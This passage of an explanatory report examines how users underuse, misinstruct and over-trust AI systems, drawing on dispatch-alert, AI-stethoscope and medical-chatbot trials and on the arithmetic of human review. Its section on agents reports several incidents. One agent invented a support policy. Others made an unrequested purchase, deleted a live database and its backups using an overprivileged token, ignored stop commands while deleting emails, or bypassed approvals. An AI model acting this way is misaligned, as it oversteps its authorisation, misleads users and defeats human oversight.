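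Two other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that experience with the alerts could have improved their performance when no alert appeared. The servers were also too small, so the software processed only about three-quarters of the calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared, so they could infer very little from the absence of one.

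### Approvals and later use

The system's record of approvals is mixed.

| Review | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Data Protection Agency | For the trial; no exact date published | The team registered the study |
| Danish Patient Safety Authority | For the trial; no exact date published | Approved the study |
| Research ethics committee, Capital Region of Denmark | For the trial; no exact date published | Waived ethical approval and advance registration |
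| ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials | August 2019, 11 months after the trial began | The team registered the trial retrospectively |
| European CE marking as a medical device | None at the time of the 2021 assessment | Zicari and colleagues thought the system very likely counted as a medical device |
| Assessment against the EU ethics guidelines | First findings in July 2021 | A list of concerns, with no approval |

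The dispatchers also gave written consent to take part in the trial. These reviews establish compliance only for the alert's use in a research study in 2018 and 2019. Zicari and colleagues did not determine whether the service held every authorisation it needed for routine use, though the team responsible told them that it had followed the law. The alert clearly performed to specification, because its sensitivity and specificity in live calls were within a percentage point of those in the earlier test. It is a weaker example of a system that passed an ethics review and then failed through use.

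The emergency service put the alert into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial results appeared in January 2021. The regional government's catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (Region Hovedstaden, 2021), calls it a permanent part of decision support, under the heading that AI saves more lives. In the catalogue, the service's director says the software makes it possible to recognise 10 per cent more arrests, a figure that describes what the software can detect. The trial had found no clear gain in how many arrests dispatchers recognised with its help. Amann and colleagues reported that the alert was still in use in February 2022, but neither account gives figures for how dispatchers responded to it after the launch.

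Two of the Copenhagen researchers now work in the neighbouring region, where their unit is developing a stroke alert with Corti. Region Sjælland's *Årsrapport for forskning i Præhospitalt Center 2024* reports that the software recognised 63 per cent of strokes in a test on medical helpline calls, while staff recognised 52.7 per cent. Of the calls the software flagged, 24.9 per cent were strokes, compared with 17.1 per cent of the calls where staff suspected one. The cardiac arrest software had been much less precise than the people it advised, so staff have a better reason to take the stroke alert seriously. The unit also plans to show dispatchers which words led to an alert.

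### The AI stethoscope trial

A larger trial in Britain tested an AI stethoscope that clinicians could choose not to use. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), and heart valve disease.

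The device had a stronger record of approvals than the Copenhagen alert. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) state that the UK Health Research Authority gave ethical approval and that the stethoscope and its algorithms carried the UK marking for moderate-risk medical devices. The health authorities in both trial regions had also agreed guidelines on what clinicians should do with the results.

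The main analysis was by *intention to treat*, which compares groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not anyone used the tool. The stethoscope group therefore included all 701,933 patients registered with the 96 practices that received stethoscopes, although the great majority were never examined with one. Keeping these patients in the group preserves the benefit of randomisation. Chance alone decided which practices received the device, so the two groups should differ systematically only in that respect. The analysis measures the effect of supplying the stethoscope, which a health service needs to know before it buys thousands of them.

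Supplying the stethoscope did not raise the detection of heart failure. The rate of new diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate in the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The upper end of that interval is a rise of about 2 per cent, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise of 22 per cent.

Clinicians used the stethoscope sparingly. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each over a year, which covered at most 1.8 per cent of the registered patients. Use also declined over time. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze quotes Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation as saying that many practices used the device infrequently or stopped altogether.

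The researchers had planned to watch for this. Their protocol treated an average of fewer than five recordings a month per practice as a reason to intervene. Over the year the practices averaged about 11, above that threshold. But a typical practice had some 7,300 patients, so five recordings a month would reach less than 1 per cent of them in a year. A threshold that low could detect practices that had abandoned the device, but not those that used it too rarely to affect the number of diagnoses.

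### Why the examined patients prove less than they seem to

The trial team also compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope with similar patients in the other practices. Among those examined, detection was 2.33 times as high for heart failure, 3.45 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times for valve disease. *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, a summary from the NIHR Imperial Biomedical Research Centre, one of the trial's backers, attributes the lack of an overall effect mainly to too many GPs not using the device consistently. The higher detection rates do not necessarily mean that full use would have doubled the detection of heart failure across the whole population.

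The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) why that does not follow. The researchers randomly assigned stethoscopes to practices, but clinicians chose which patients to examine with them. A GP is more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has swollen ankles, and such patients are more likely to have heart failure regardless of the instrument used. The researchers tried to correct for this by choosing comparison patients with similar records, but a doctor's hunch often goes unrecorded. They could also link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed.

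The overall result gives another reason for caution. Let *s* be the share of the stethoscope group's heart failure diagnoses that would have arisen among the examined patients anyway, and let *r* be the true effect of an examination on detection. If the device has no effect on anyone else, the rate for the whole group changes by a factor of

1 + *s*(*r* − 1).

If the examined patients had only average risk, *s* would be at most 1.8 per cent, and a true *r* of 2.33 would raise the total by about 2 per cent, too little for a trial of this size to detect. But patients whom a GP chooses to examine probably have more than average risk. If they accounted for 5 per cent of diagnoses, the same *r* would raise the total by nearly 7 per cent, well above the top of the trial's interval. The confidence interval for 2.33 runs from 1.28 to 4.26, and an *r* of 1.28 would raise the total by just over 1 per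 cent, which fits the data better. Chance differences between the practices could also have hidden a larger effect, so this calculation does not rule one out.

Universal use of the AI stethoscope would also require GPs to test patients they are not worried about. Heart failure is rarer among these patients, so a larger share of positive results would be false. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to a follow-up blood test or heart scan. The researchers advise using it only for patients with symptoms. The sensible target is therefore well short of universal use, and the trial did not measure how close practices came to it.

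The device's accuracy is also in some doubt. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's article, puts its sensitivity in the trial's secondary analyses at between 20 and 40 per cent and says he could not find how the researchers had established who was really ill. In a separate study that Hinze describes, the AI stethoscope detected 92.3 per cent of significant valve disease and an ordinary one 46.2 per cent. But that study included only 13 patients with audible valve disease, so the difference amounts to 12 cases against 6, and trained study coordinators used the device in place of GPs. TRICORDER is good evidence that supplying an approved device can have no measurable effect, but weaker evidence that disuse was the only reason.

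### Causes of disuse and who can fix them

Both systems produced many false alarms, but they probably mattered more in Copenhagen. The alert interrupted dispatchers during calls, and they had many chances to learn that it was usually wrong. GPs had to choose to use the stethoscope, so many could stop using it before they had seen enough results to judge its accuracy.

Extra work seems to have been the larger obstacle for GPs. Besides making the 15-second recording, clinicians had to install an app on their own phones, pair each phone with the stethoscopes in the practice and obtain a clean signal. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, attributes the falling use to extra steps and poor integration with electronic health records. In *The algorithm is not enough*, a secondary account of the clinician survey, Pillay adds that staff had to enter results by hand and ranked integration with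 the records system above payment as a way to increase use. Clinicians have an interest in blaming the equipment, but their preference for less work over more money makes their explanation more credible.

An earlier American trial had a better result with a system that analysed electrocardiograms (ECGs), the recordings of the heart's electrical activity that clinics already make. According to the review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, the trial involved 120 primary care teams, and those with the AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1 per cent of patients, compared with 1.6 per cent for the others. The better result is consistent with the idea that AI helps more when it fits into existing work, but the two trials also differed in their patients and algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show how much convenience mattered.

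The alert in Copenhagen appeared automatically, so extra steps cannot explain what happened there. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers distrusted it because it gave false alarms, offered no explanation or confidence level, and left them responsible for the decision. This is plausible, but it comes from workshops with the system's initiators and outside experts, not from a survey of the dispatchers. "Distrust" may also be the wrong word if the dispatchers had a fairly accurate sense of how often the alerts were right.

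Explanations might help a dispatcher separate correct alerts from false ones, for instance by showing that the software had reacted to the words "blue lips". But Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made a system's errors harder to spot and did not make people more likely to follow it. Explanations would not reduce the number of false alerts, so they would help only if dispatchers could use them to dismiss false alerts quickly.

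| Cause of disuse | Who can change it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Developer, with the organisation that sets the threshold | Raise specificity, or ask for a cheaper response to each alert |
| Extra steps | Developer and organisation | Remove logins and pairing, and allow time for the rest |
| Poor fit with records | Developer, records supplier and organisation | Send results to the patient's record automatically |
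| Distrust that the evidence supports | Developer and organisation | Improve the system and tell users how each alert turned out |
| Distrust that the evidence does not support | Organisation and user | Provide training and feedback, and take account of them |

Users control very little of this. A dispatcher cannot change the threshold, and a GP cannot connect a stethoscope to the national records system. Users are responsible for doing a quick check that the protocol requires, learning to use a device once they have had proper training and time, and reporting a problem before they give up on the system. Even training depends first on the organisation. Copenhagen's dispatchers had one-hour sessions at staff meetings and a pilot month with the alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more education.

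The TRICORDER protocol included similar remedies. If use fell too low, the trial's steering committee could interview frequent and infrequent users, repeat the training, supply newer equipment or connect the stethoscope to the records system. It could also take stethoscopes from practices that were not using them and offer them to others.

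## How users instruct systems and delegate to them

People who willingly use a system can still get little benefit from it. They have to tell it what they need and, if it can act on their behalf, decide how much to leave to it. Someone who does either badly mismanages the system in the sense defined earlier, although the fault may lie with whoever designed it or chose to deploy it.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

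*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The trial involved 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema, and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions the symptoms could indicate. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide for themselves what to mention.

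The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Separately, the researchers entered the full scenarios and questions into each model 600 times. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o simulated the patient.

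| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Participants with their usual sources | About 47% | No clear difference from those with a model |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Participants who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who used their usual sources. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the control group's score as 47 per cent, which fits that ratio if the three chatbot groups together scored about 34 per cent. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing the right course of action, and 43.0 per cent of all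 responses were right. By a rough calculation, the trial could easily have missed a true gain or loss of about five percentage points for any one chatbot.

In the terms used earlier, the first result is a harm and the second is a forgone benefit. The second matters more to patients, because the choice between resting at home and calling an ambulance determines what care they get, but it is less clearly an interaction failure. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time, so perfect communication might not have raised participants far above that level. The models were much better at naming conditions, where the gap between model and participant was about 60 percentage points.

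An ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved only the experiment, not the use of the chatbots with patients, and Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three was ready for that use. The trial is therefore evidence about how people instruct a knowledgeable system, but not an example of a system that failed while complying with ethical guidelines.

### Where the advice was lost

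In conversation with participants, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0 per cent and Command R+ in 73.2 per cent. The average was about 69 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent when the models had the full text. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-text test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

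Incomplete descriptions explain much of the earlier loss. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. If that figure comes from the 16 transcripts, it overstates user error. Few people tell a doctor everything in their first sentence, and in 7 of the 16 transcripts the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked.

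The chatbots also misread what participants wrote. In two transcripts, the chatbot expanded on a single term that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, the chatbot first replied correctly, then made wrong suggestions after the participant added detail. One British participant received part of an American telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some participants coped well with such errors. One participant with the kidney stone scenario redirected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and then reached the right answer.

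The later and larger loss seems to reflect participants' difficulty in telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were right, rather than stubbornness. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were on the list. They chose only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions, about as one would expect of people without medical training. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The scoring may exaggerate the loss a little, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be correct.

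GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants with the headache scenario. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other described a sudden headache that was the worst ever, and GPT-4o advised seeking emergency care. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke, so resting at home could have been fatal.

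Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the *New York Times* that very small words make very big differences. These two conversations cannot prove it, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a test in which researchers entered each case into GPT-5 several times. In 42 per cent of cases, the advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Users face a similar difficulty whether wording or chance changes the answer, because they cannot tell from one reply what a second attempt would have produced.

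The designers are mostly responsible for the incomplete descriptions. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, points out that doctors learn which questions to ask people who do not know what matters. In the headache case, the participant who got the wrong advice had already mentioned a stiff neck, which is a serious warning sign, and asking how the pain began would have revealed another. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis. A system that waits for patients to volunteer their history leaves much of a doctor's work to people who are less able to do it.

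User impatience does not seem to be a good reason to skip questions about context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports from interviews that lay people value these questions even when they delay the answer by several turns. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as an earlier version did.

### Why exam scores and simulated patients missed it

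The models' test results alone would have given little reason to expect this outcome. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard test built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60 per cent. In several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions, but fewer than 20 per cent of participants succeeded.

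Simulated patients came closer to the average human result, but their scores still did not predict how well people would do in a given scenario. For choosing the course of action, a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of only two to three points among people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none, while real participants given the same symptoms wrote very different messages. The comparison strongly supports testing with real users before release.

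### How far the result applies to newer systems

The researchers collected the trial's data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI says it has since phased out the version of ChatGPT they tested. It also says its newer models make far fewer common errors. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better too.

Critics have also questioned the set-up. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, noted that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. Participants had only a script to draw on, so they couldn't answer every question a real patient could. But fear might make a real patient's account less orderly, so using invented cases could have biased the result in either direction. The Decoder adds that the researchers connected to the models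 directly, without the background instructions that companies give to products such as ChatGPT. Those instructions can make a chatbot ask more questions, so the trial may have underestimated the consumer products available at the time. The trial also included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

More recent tests, which used written queries instead of human users, show that AI systems still had trouble judging urgency in 2026. heise's *ChatGPT Health* reports that the health version of ChatGPT, tested with 960 queries, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of genuine emergencies. For some severe asthma attacks, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that when a query mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted,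 mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

The rate of missed emergencies may not carry over to ordinary conversations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on similar cases, and found that the question format affected how often they seemed to fail. Its first experiment changed the format and the background instructions together, so that comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

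People with more medical knowledge can gain a great deal from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without one. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a list of suggestions, both of which Oxford's participants found hard. The trials also used different cases and models, so knowledge may not be the whole explanation. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone.

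*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registry entry from Veeva, describes a larger trial in China, with 6,360 lay participants, that could help show whether the Oxford result holds for other models. The trial compares a search engine with two DeepSeek models, one of them a reasoning model. Participants in the LLM group answer first unaided and then again with the model's help.

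Many people already rely on such advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day. Rebecca Payne, the doctor who led the trial's medical side, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The transcripts support her warning for individuals, but the comparison with people who used their normal sources is less alarming for the public as a whole. Those people did not choose a clearly better course of action, and they also underestimated urgency.

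### When the system acts

A participant in the Oxford trial who received bad advice could still decide not to follow it. An AI agent can remove that choice by sending the email or deleting the file itself. Wang and colleagues used the 695 incidents mentioned earlier to classify what goes wrong between people and agents. Two researchers described 200 of the incidents in their own words and grouped the descriptions by what had failed. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 failure modes, divided among three stages.

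They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 incidents autonomy was low, meaning the user took part at each step, as in an ordinary chat. In the other 242, the agent led the work, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

| Stage | What went wrong | Incidents at low autonomy | Incidents at high autonomy |
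|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| | Users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Users could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent went beyond what users thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
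| When wrong | Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| | Somebody saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifted from its role or from what users wanted | 43 | 13 |
| | Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
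| | Users became dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

One incident can involve several modes, so the counts add up to 1,142. They do not show how common each failure is, because incident repositories depend on public reports, which favour severe or embarrassing cases, and nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. The researchers draw no conclusions about frequency from the differences between the counts.

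Some failures in the *during interaction* stage occur because users misunderstand the agent. Customers who wrote to the support address of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, got replies signed "Sam". An AI agent had written the replies, which attributed a login fault to a policy that did not exist. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. They had not been careless, since Cursor had authorized the agent to answer in its name through its official support channel, where people would normally check such a claim.

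Other failures at this stage concern the limits of the task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card. He might have avoided this by not giving the agent access to his card, but a request to find something does not normally authorise a purchase. The designer could have required confirmation before any payment, so most of the mismanagement was the designer's.

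Failures *over time* start with an arrangement that seemed to work. In one Tesla crash, the driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time, despite 13 warnings. The car went under a lorry crossing the road, and he died. He had delegated watching the road as well as steering, although he was still required to supervise. Long use without trouble had made delegating both look safe. People who delegate in this way may also lose skill.

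### Two incidents with agents

Failures *when wrong* leave people with too little time or no working way to recover, as in two of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

The first happened at PocketOS, a company that was using a Cursor coding agent for a routine job in its staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. The agent found and used a token, a kind of password for programs, from the hosting company Railway. The token was issued for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. In about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to follow what was happening or stop it, the agent deleted the company's live database and every backup of the storage volumes.

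The model made an error, because a test job gave the agent no reason to delete live data. But the agent could not have deleted it without the powerful token that PocketOS had left within its reach. The same token could also delete the company's backups. The token's designers share the blame, because a customer could not have told from its stated purpose what it could do. Whoever assigned the routine job probably made the smallest mistake.

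In the second incident, a director at Meta who worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her Gmail account. She saw it begin to delete emails in bulk and had time to react, but the several stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She had to get to her computer to shut the program down, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

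Given her job, ignorance of AI is an unlikely explanation. She took a risk by letting an agent delete messages in a real inbox, and in that sense she delegated too much. The designers had made the risk worse because she could not halt the agent through the channel for giving it orders. If the agent had been allowed to move emails into a separate folder but not delete them, the same error would have been only a nuisance.

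### How settings change the consequences

Wang and colleagues argue from such cases that deployment matters as well as the model. The deployment settings they have in mind include how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse that step.

A simple calculation shows why the first of these matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a probability *p* of doing something destructive at each step, independently of the other steps, and that a person who checks a step always prevents the damage. The probability of at least one destructive action in *n* unchecked steps is

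1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the risk of at least one failure is 9.5 per cent over 100 unchecked steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. A model ten times as reliable would reduce the risk over 1,000 steps to 9.5 per cent, but if its owner responds by letting it run for 10,000 steps, the risk returns to 63 per cent. A more reliable model therefore lowers the risk only if people do not offset the improvement by delegating more.

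The incidents are weaker evidence for the claim than an experiment would be. Nobody ran the same model on the same task under different settings, which is the test that Wang and colleagues recommend. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect differences between older and newer products. The presence of all 12 modes at both levels is only limited support, because the researchers built the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. Part of the claim doesn't depend on statistics, though, because an agent without access to a payment card cannot buy eggs with it, even if it misunderstands the request.

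*Excessive delegation* means giving a system more access, time or authority than the people responsible for it can supervise, or so much that they could not accept the harm if the system misused it. It is a form of misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. How much is excessive depends on the task. An agent that can only produce a draft can reasonably run all night, but letting it do so is reckless if it can also empty a customer database.

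Users often try to limit an agent by telling it what not to do. In the Replit case, the founder repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, and it deleted the live database anyway. Withholding an agent's permission to make changes works regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. Extra approvals help only if the agent cannot bypass them. Amazon's Kiro agent did bypass them, which was chiefly the organisation's failure because it had let the agent inherit an engineer's authority without deciding whether it should.

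Many products give users few settings between fully on and fully off. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing an existing weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. A German man whose Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 am could not stop it from his phone, and the noise ended only after the police entered his flat and unplugged it. Where a product does offer finer controls, an organisation can use them before the agent's first task to withhold live credentials, set a spending limit or keep backups where the agent cannot reach them.

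## Accepting output without checking it

Most AI systems leave the final decision to a person, who accepts or rejects the system's output. Ethical guidelines depend on this step because rejecting a wrong output prevents the harm it would cause. Researchers measure how often people do this by deliberately giving them some wrong outputs.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It first drew researchers' attention in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as the hospital doctor did. In an error of commission, they act on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, a paper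 on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10 per cent of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
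|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table sorts decisions by outcome, but automation bias is one way of reaching an outcome. A doctor who studies a film closely, sees nothing and accepts the program's incorrect all-clear has relied on the program too much, but without automation bias. Kahn and colleagues count every acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias and every rejection of right advice as *algorithm aversion*, a distrust of automated advice that leads people to prefer their own judgement. This makes the counting easy, but a single decision seldom shows why someone made it. Comparing how people do on the same cases with and without the wrong output gives better evidence of bias.

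People can't aim directly for appropriate reliance because they don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. They can only choose how carefully to check. A doctor who glances at films the program has cleared will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. Whether a glance is enough depends on how much more a longer look would find and how bad a miss would be.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *r* of its right ones by replacing them with something wrong. The final answer is wrong if the system made an error that the reviewer missed, or if the reviewer spoiled a right output. The joint error is therefore

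(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *ar*.

With *a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.02, this comes to 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049, or 4.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without review. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones and spoils 19 of the 950 right ones, which reduces the total number of errors by one.

Review lowers the number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled outputs, which means that

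*d*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side rises steeply as the system improves. The table keeps the reviewer's *d* at 0.4.

| System's accuracy (*a*) | Error without review | Joint error if *r* = 0.02 | Highest *r* at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The same reviewer removes nearly a third of the weakest system's errors but more than doubles the number made by the best system. When a system is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors adds more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about one correct output in 250.

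Holding *d* constant is also optimistic, because a better system needs a better reviewer but gives that reviewer less reason to concentrate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction.

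Experiments suggest that 0.4 is not a pessimistic value for *d*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups departed from it about one time in five, which is ten times the *r* in the example. Some of that was probably ordinary disagreement about a graded scale. But if *r* were 0.2, even a reviewer who caught every error would make a 95 per cent accurate system less accurate.

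The medical reference service epocrates summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results when the people alone outperformed the model. An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

That doesn't settle whether to remove the reviewer, partly because the formula treats all errors as equally bad. Of the 866 films that the hospital's program clears each month, 2 show a collapsed lung. A careful doctor finds 1.95 of these on average. If the doctor also wrongly reports a collapse in 2 of the other 864, review slightly increases the number of errors, but patients still gain, since an unnecessary second scan is much less harmful than a missed collapse. If each missed error is *k* times as harmful as a spoiled output, review is worthwhile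 when *d*/*r* exceeds *a*/[*k*(1 − *a*)]. The reviewer's task can also be harder than the formula allows for. When the question is yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one.

Review can also be useful as insurance. If a fault reduces the system's accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent, the reviewer in the example cuts the error rate from 50 to 31 per cent. An organisation might reasonably pay for a reviewer who achieves almost nothing in a normal month so that one is in place when a fault occurs. For this to work, the reviewer would need to notice the fault, or at least keep rejecting wrong outputs while it lasts.

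### Trained doctors with faulty advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of automation bias among doctors who diagnose with ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources.

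Half the doctors were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors offered the original recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those offered the faulty ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors offered faulty recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

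These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the drop in the faulty cases was about 28 points. That is a large effect for people who had recently studied how to evaluate such output and were free to ignore it.

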